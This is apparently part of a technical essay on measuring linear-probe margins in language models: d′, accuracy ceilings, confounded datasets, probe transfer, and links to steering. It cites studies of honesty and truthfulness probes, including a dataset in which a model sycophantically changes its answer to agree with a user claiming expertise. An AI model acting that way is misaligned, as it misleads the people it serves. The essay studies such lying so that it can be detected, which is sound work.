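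### Aiming for the middle of the range

The most useful tasks have accuracies roughly midway between chance and the ceiling, a midpoint of 0.75 for two balanced classes, because of how accuracy responds to changes in d′. The table shows how accuracy changes when d′ doubles from three starting points.

| d′ before and after doubling | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.540 | 0.579 | 4 points |
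| 1.35 and 2.7 | 0.750 | 0.911 | 16 points |
| 6 and 12 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.1 points |

With 64 prompts, the standard error at an accuracy of 0.75 is about 5 points, so only the change in the middle row would stand out. A small proportional change in d′ is easiest to detect when the starting accuracy is about 0.94. But a task with that accuracy at a typical layer would leave the better layers little room to improve, so a starting accuracy anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 is reasonable.

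One task rarely suits every layer, because a probe that scores 0.75 at layer 5 may well reach the ceiling by layer 10. A series of three or four tasks of increasing difficulty avoids this. For example, a researcher could choose tasks on which a middle layer scores about 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, and report the difficulty at which each layer falls below 0.75. The researcher should set the difficulty levels on pilot prompts and collect new prompts for the comparison, because choosing the levels on the final prompts would favour some layers by chance.

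### From a harder task back to the original margin

A harder concept is a different concept, so one could object that its score doesn't give the margin of the original. This objection is correct for composed concepts. In the XOR example, the adjective has a margin of 1 whatever the value of c.

Testing a harder concept can even rank two layers in the wrong order. Suppose the adjective has a margin of 1 at the first layer and 0.3 at the second, while the XOR has margins of 0.2 and 0.3. With a spread of 0.1, the adjective's accuracy is at least 0.998 at both layers, and a test with 64 prompts will usually give 1.000 for each. The XOR accuracies are 0.977 and 0.999. Using XOR as a stand-in for plain sentiment would therefore suggest that the second layer separates sentiment better, although the adjective's margin there is less than a third as wide. The composed moral pairs have the same limitation.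 Their accuracy of 0.77 measures how well OLMo-2 separates those pairs but does not estimate the margin behind the 0.96.

Testing a graded series within one concept can reveal more about the margin. Suppose each step on a scale of concreteness moves the activation the same distance in the same direction, with constant spread. Then d′ is proportional to the number of steps between the two classes. If representations A and B have d′ values of 12 and 6 when the classes are eight steps apart, probe accuracy is nearly perfect for both, but it differs between them when the classes are fewer steps apart.

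| Steps between the classes | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | over 0.99999 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.933 | 0.773 |
| 1 | 0.773 | 0.646 |

A's accuracy at one step implies a d′ of 1.5 per step, and so 12 for the full contrast. The same calculation gives 6 for B. The researcher has used tasks with accuracy well below 100% to estimate the separation where accuracy is perfect.

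This works only if the whole series lies along one direction. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) offers some support for this in the case of concreteness. It studies four model families and finds that language models encode concreteness along a consistent direction, which also distinguishes literal from figurative uses of a noun. A researcher can test the assumption by training one probe on the extreme contrast and applying it to the narrower ones. If it does much worse than probes trained on each narrow contrast, the direction changes along the scale. The constant b will usually need adjusting because the midpoint moves, but d′ doesn't depend on b.

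The steps needn't be equal, and the Manchester results suggest that they aren't for concreteness. The researcher can measure d′ for each pair of neighbouring levels and add the values, as long as the direction and the spread stay roughly constant. The total should match the d′ computed directly from the probe's scores on the extreme contrast. If the direct value is much larger, the extreme examples may differ in something besides the concept, such as word length or topic, that makes them easier to tell apart.

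## What a wide margin does not show

Even a correctly measured margin shows only how far one set of prompts lies from one boundary. People readily conclude that a concept with a wide margin is "robust", but that word has at least four meanings, and each needs a different test.

| Meaning of "robust" | Test |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of random noise | Add noise to the activations and measure the probe's accuracy |
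| Stability under rewording | Paraphrase the prompts and apply the same probe |
| Transfer to new data | Apply the same probe to another dataset |
| Use by the model | Change the activations along the probe direction and see whether the model's answers change |

The margin directly measures only how well a linear probe tolerates random noise, because it determines the probe's accuracy under Gaussian noise. Whether it predicts the other three is an empirical question. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the relevant studies usually report accuracy, AUROC or another measure of separation instead of the margin.

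### Random noise and rewording

Random noise with σ = 1 in 1,152 dimensions moves an activation about 34 units overall, but only about 1 unit along the probe direction. A change of wording that also moves the activation 34 units, but at a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the probe direction, shifts it 6.8 units along that direction. This is enough to move an average prompt from representation A across the boundary, which lies 6 units from the class means.

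If rewording shifts both classes equally, the researcher can correct for it by adjusting the constant b. Such a shift doesn't change AUROC, so it can't explain why Zolfaghari's honesty probe for Gemma-2-9B withstood noise but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on paraphrased questions. A change in the direction that separates the classes could explain this result.

The direction that separates two classes can change greatly with the prompt format. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven prompt formats for 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each format, they computed the difference between the mean activations for answers that match a behaviour and those that don't. The cosine similarities between these differences ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 across formats. Some of this variation arises because only some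 formats already include the answer, so the activations come from different tokens. But even among formats that include it, the similarity was as low as 0.25. At that similarity, a probe that pointed along one format's direction would have a mean margin of 1.5 on another format's prompts, if the class means there were 6 units from the boundary along the second format's direction.

### A wide margin for the wrong concept

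*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deductive reasoning applies rules, inductive reasoning generalizes from examples, and abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation. The 250 questions for each kind came from a different benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. A logistic-regression probe on the last input token reached 100% balanced accuracy in cross-validation at layer 32 of 40.

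The classes also seem to have been far apart. For every pair, the distance between the class centres was greater than the average radius of the two classes. If each class varied equally in about 25 directions, this would mean a d′ of more than 5. (Their estimates of the classes' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the points vary locally, were between 20.6 and 33.6.)

The benchmarks differ in much more than the kind of reasoning. LogiQA has passages with four answer options, ARC has science questions with four options, and αNLI has pairs of observations with two options. Because each kind of reasoning comes from one benchmark, a probe that detects the benchmark gets every label right.

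Sahoo and colleagues ran several controls:

- **Benchmark labels:** A probe for the benchmark also scored 100%. This had to happen, because the two sets of labels are identical.
- **Number of options:** A classifier that knew only the number of answer options scored 33.3%. It should have reached 66.7%, by recognizing every αNLI question and getting half of the others right, so this test was probably faulty.
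- **Four-option questions only:** Accuracy for LogiQA against ARC was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the only difference.
- **Residuals:** They used regression to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the predictions. A new probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance.

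Sahoo and colleagues conclude from the residuals that format explains the entire separation. But the benchmark variable in their regression is the label itself, so subtracting what it predicts makes the class means nearly equal and leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. The subtraction would also have removed a genuine representation of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal, and leave a version without the benchmark variable to future work.

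Their behavioural evidence is also limited. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds, and the intended description was the closest in 42.5% of cases. They interpret this as evidence of a largely uniform strategy, but with 750 questions, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance.

The causal test added the difference between two class means to the activations while the model answered up to 15 questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or 0.286. The test could hardly have detected a moderate effect, since 40% of the questions is at most six.

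Perfect accuracy and wide separation on this dataset are therefore no evidence that Qwen represents the three kinds of reasoning separately, although it may still do so. A probe on the input embedding at the same position would not have exposed the problem, because every prompt ends with the same words. A probe on the embeddings averaged over the whole prompt would be a better baseline.

A confound can have a wide margin because the margin includes every consistent difference between the classes. Suppose the intended concept places each prompt 1 unit from the boundary along one coordinate, and a difference in format places it 5 units away along another. The maximum-margin boundary uses both, and its margin is

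√(1² + 5²) = 5.1

The margin would still be 5 if the model didn't represent the concept at all, but it would fall to 1 if the researcher removed the difference in format. Poorly controlled prompts can therefore produce wider margins than well controlled ones.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found a similar problem in ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained probes for 148 types of object, such as horses, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Every training set was perfectly separable, as expected with so few images in so many dimensions, and average accuracy on new images was 81%. For each object, they then trained a second probe to distinguish the first probe's false positives from other images without the object. The second probe's training set contained no images of the object, yet the probe detected the object with an average accuracy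 of 74%.

The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas the similarity between probes for two related objects, sinks and toilets, was 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the original probes' accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object. The method exaggerates this somewhat because it selects images that score highly along the first probe's direction, which tends to make the second probe point the same way even if those scores are due to chance variation. The result is still a good reason not to infer from accuracy alone that a probe has found the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose additional metrics, including whether the probe responds to the right part of an image and whether its output changes little when the image is altered.

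### Transfer between kinds of truth

A confound does the most harm when the data change. In the example with a margin of 5.1, if the new prompts all have the same format, the probe's margin falls to 1/5.1, or about 0.2, because it gives most of its weight to a coordinate that no longer differs between the classes. A probe trained on prompts of a single format would have a margin of 1 on both its training prompts and the new ones. With a spread of 0.25 in each direction, both probes score over 99.99% on their own training data. On the new prompts, the wide-margin probe scores 78% and the single-format probe still scores over 99.99%.

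*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer on several kinds of true and false statements. Five datasets covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A sixth covered sycophantic lying, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A seventh covered expectation-inverted lying, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements violated the user's expectation and counted as lies. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

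Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any one of the first five datasets also transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC on the two kinds of lying was only about 0.55. The probe for expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 when tested on the five datasets, so it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. The comparison uses AUROC rather than margins, so it doesn't show whether probes with wider margins transferred better.

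A short calculation shows why they might not. On the new dataset, let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance within each class. The best linear probe there has weights w_B = Σ⁻¹δ. The d′ of an old probe with weights w_A is then

d′ = w_A·δ / √(w_A·Σw_A) = c × (best d′ on the new dataset)

where c is the correlation between the two probes' scores within each class. The old probe's margin on its own data doesn't appear in this formula. The table assumes normally distributed scores and a best d′ of 6 on the new dataset.

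| Correlation c | Old probe's d′ | Old probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.99999 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| −0.14 | −0.82 | 0.28 |

Ying and colleagues found almost exactly this kind of relationship. They compared pairs of probes using a version of cosine similarity that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it, which is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores over all the test examples. This measure accounted for 98% of the variance in AUROC between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But calculating it requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it is more useful for explaining a failure to transfer than for predicting one.

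A probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well on each as the best individual probe. A general direction therefore exists, but a probe trained on one dataset may not find it. Choosing the widest margin on one dataset can even move the probe further from that direction, as in the format example.

Transfer also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on four of the factual datasets had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B. In the versions trained as chat assistants, the AUROC was only 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B.

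### Good representations and wrong answers

Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, compared what vision-language models represent with what they answer. In each puzzle, six images follow a rule and six don't, and the model has to decide whether a thirteenth image follows it. The baseline was a separate linear classifier for each puzzle, which averaged the vision encoder's outputs for each group of six and assigned the thirteenth image to the group with the more similar average.

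The table gives accuracies for Phi 3.5 Vision, a model with 4.2 billion parameters, on two sets of puzzles. OpenWorld is about general visual concepts, and HOI is about people's interactions with objects.

| Method | OpenWorld | HOI |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on image representations | 84.0% | 71.9% |
| Model's own answers | 59.0% | 52.1% |
| Model's answers after postfix tuning | 94.2% | 63.2% |
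| Model's answers after LoRA fine-tuning | 92.2% | 78.6% |

Postfix tuning trains additional inputs that can't alter the image representations. On OpenWorld, it raised answer accuracy by 35 percentage points, so those representations must already have contained the information in a form the model could learn to use. On HOI, answer accuracy exceeded the linear baseline only after fine-tuning changed the model's weights.

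Part of the original gap came from the prompt. When Vompa and colleagues grouped the images by category at the end of the prompt, Phi's accuracy on OpenWorld rose from 59.0% to 79.4%, while the linear baseline stayed the same. The classifier also has an easier job, since it compares the groups without having to follow instructions. Even so, the study is good evidence that a model can represent a distinction and fail to use it in its answers. Because the classifier's accuracy is well below 100%, the study doesn't show whether a wider margin at perfect accuracy makes a model more likely to use the distinction.

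Linear separability isn't necessary for a correct answer either. In Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the linear classifier's accuracy on OpenWorld fell from 86.8% at the vision encoder to 74.8% at the language model's last layer, but the model answered 93.6% of the puzzles correctly. It evidently used something other than the separation this classifier measures.

Ying and colleagues also found that a direction can separate truth from falsehood without helping the model answer correctly. When they moved activations along the direction that separated the two across all datasets, the model performed slightly worse. Moving activations along a truth direction specific to one dataset did make the model more confident in correct answers.

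### Separation and steering

Ying and colleagues' intervention is an example of steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector is usually the difference between the two class means. If the margin predicts whether a model uses the information the probe detects, steering should work better for behaviours whose classes are further apart.

Braun and colleagues tested this on their 36 behaviours. They projected the activations from layer 13 onto the line between the class means and computed d′. To measure steering, they recorded how much the vector increased the model's preference for the answer that matched the behaviour, and how often it decreased that preference. Behaviours with a higher d′ showed larger effects and fewer decreases. Overall, steering decreased the preference on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across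 behaviours.

They describe the relation without giving a correlation coefficient in the text. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, give one for six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They define a signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 2)

where μ is the difference between the class means. They define steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against the multiple of μ that they add. The correlation between the two was 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variance. It was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Manifold capacity was less informative, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.76 in the individual models.

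These correlations are strong, but there are three reasons not to read them as evidence that wide margins cause effective steering. One is that a longer μ increases both the SNR and the measured steering effect, because it makes each multiple of the steering vector a larger push. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the personality datasets by using only ‖μ‖² as the predictor. The full SNR predicted better in most of the models, so length isn't the whole explanation, but steering with vectors of equal length would be a cleaner test.

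Another reason is that SNR isn't a margin. It includes the variance in every direction, whereas d′ includes only the variance along the probe direction. With equal noise in N directions, SNR is d′²/(2N). SNR is therefore 0.06 for representation A, with a d′ of 12 and noise in 1,152 dimensions, but 1.8 for a version of B with a d′ of 6 and noise in only ten dimensions. SNR may predict steering because it reflects how accurately the researcher has estimated the steering direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai's simulations with a known concept direction support this, as SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely μ matched that direction.

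Finally, neither study keeps accuracy fixed at 100%. In Braun and colleagues' data, the classes for the less steerable behaviours overlapped along the line between the means, so accuracy along that line would also have distinguished these behaviours from the more steerable ones. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, comes closer to testing perfect accuracy. It also projects the activations onto directions found by linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression. In its example of a less steerable behaviour, discriminant analysis separated the classes completely, but with a lower d′ than for a highly steerable one.

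However, the thesis fitted these directions to the same 1,000 activations that it then projected onto them. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so some hyperplane could probably have separated those 1,000 however they were labelled. Repeating the analysis on held-out activations would show whether d′ still predicts steering among behaviours that a probe classifies perfectly.

### When a thin margin is enough

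A model can also use a small difference effectively if its later layers amplify it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in a one-layer transformer. The model receives a subject, an attribute and a second subject, then predicts the second subject's attribute. In training, the two attributes are either both correct or both random, so whether the first is correct helps predict the second.

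The model adds together what it expects from the subject and what it expects from the attribute, with opposite signs. If the attribute is correct, these contributions partly cancel, and the activation is shorter than for an incorrect attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no hyperplane separates correct from incorrect attributes at this point. A normalization step then rescales every activation to length 1, which makes the classes linearly separable. In a symmetric version of the model, the margin is at least

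(1/(2√2)) × (1 − 1/√(1 + α² + β²))

where α and β are the strengths of the learned associations. If both are 0.1, this guarantees a margin of only 0.0035, and if both are 1, it guarantees 0.15. The same difference in length also affects the prediction. After a correct first attribute, normalization increases the score of the correct second attribute relative to the alternatives, so the model becomes more confident.

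A linear probe placed before the normalization step would fail, although the model later uses the difference. The proof assumes a particular structure in the model's weights, similar to the one Ravfogel and colleagues observed after training. It does not establish how often large language models rely on this mechanism.

If a later layer multiplies one direction by 100, it also multiplies the noise along that direction by 100. Amplification can therefore compensate for a margin that is thin relative to the size of the activations, but not for a low d′.

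### Testing the margin with accuracy held at the ceiling

To test whether the margin predicts transfer, a researcher could collect many concepts whose probes make no errors on several hundred held-out prompts. They would record each probe's margin, then apply the unchanged probe to a new dataset and measure d′ there. They should also train a new probe on that dataset to find the best possible d′. Otherwise, a correlation between margin and d′ could arise because some concepts are easy to separate on any dataset, rather than because the original boundary transfers well.

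Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 independent concepts, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Several layers of one model don't count as independent concepts. Wilam's probes for Python constructs would be a convenient starting point, because most are already near the accuracy ceiling. The new dataset could be code from public repositories instead of constructed examples.

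Testing whether the model uses a concept requires an intervention. Suppose a layer separates the concept as well as representation A does. While the model processes each prompt, the researcher shifts the activations 3 units along the probe direction, toward the boundary. This halves the distance from the class means to the boundary, so the layer now separates the concept only as well as representation B does. The probe would usually still score 1.000 on 64 prompts.

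The researcher then compares the model's answers with and without the shift, on a task that depends on the concept. Shifts of the same length in random directions measure the effect of any disturbance of that size. If shifts toward the boundary do more damage than random ones, the model uses the extra distance that accuracy can't measure. If they do no more damage, the model may not use that direction, or it may recover the concept from other directions or earlier tokens. Training a new probe at a later layer can help distinguish these possibilities by showing whether the margin has returned to its original width.
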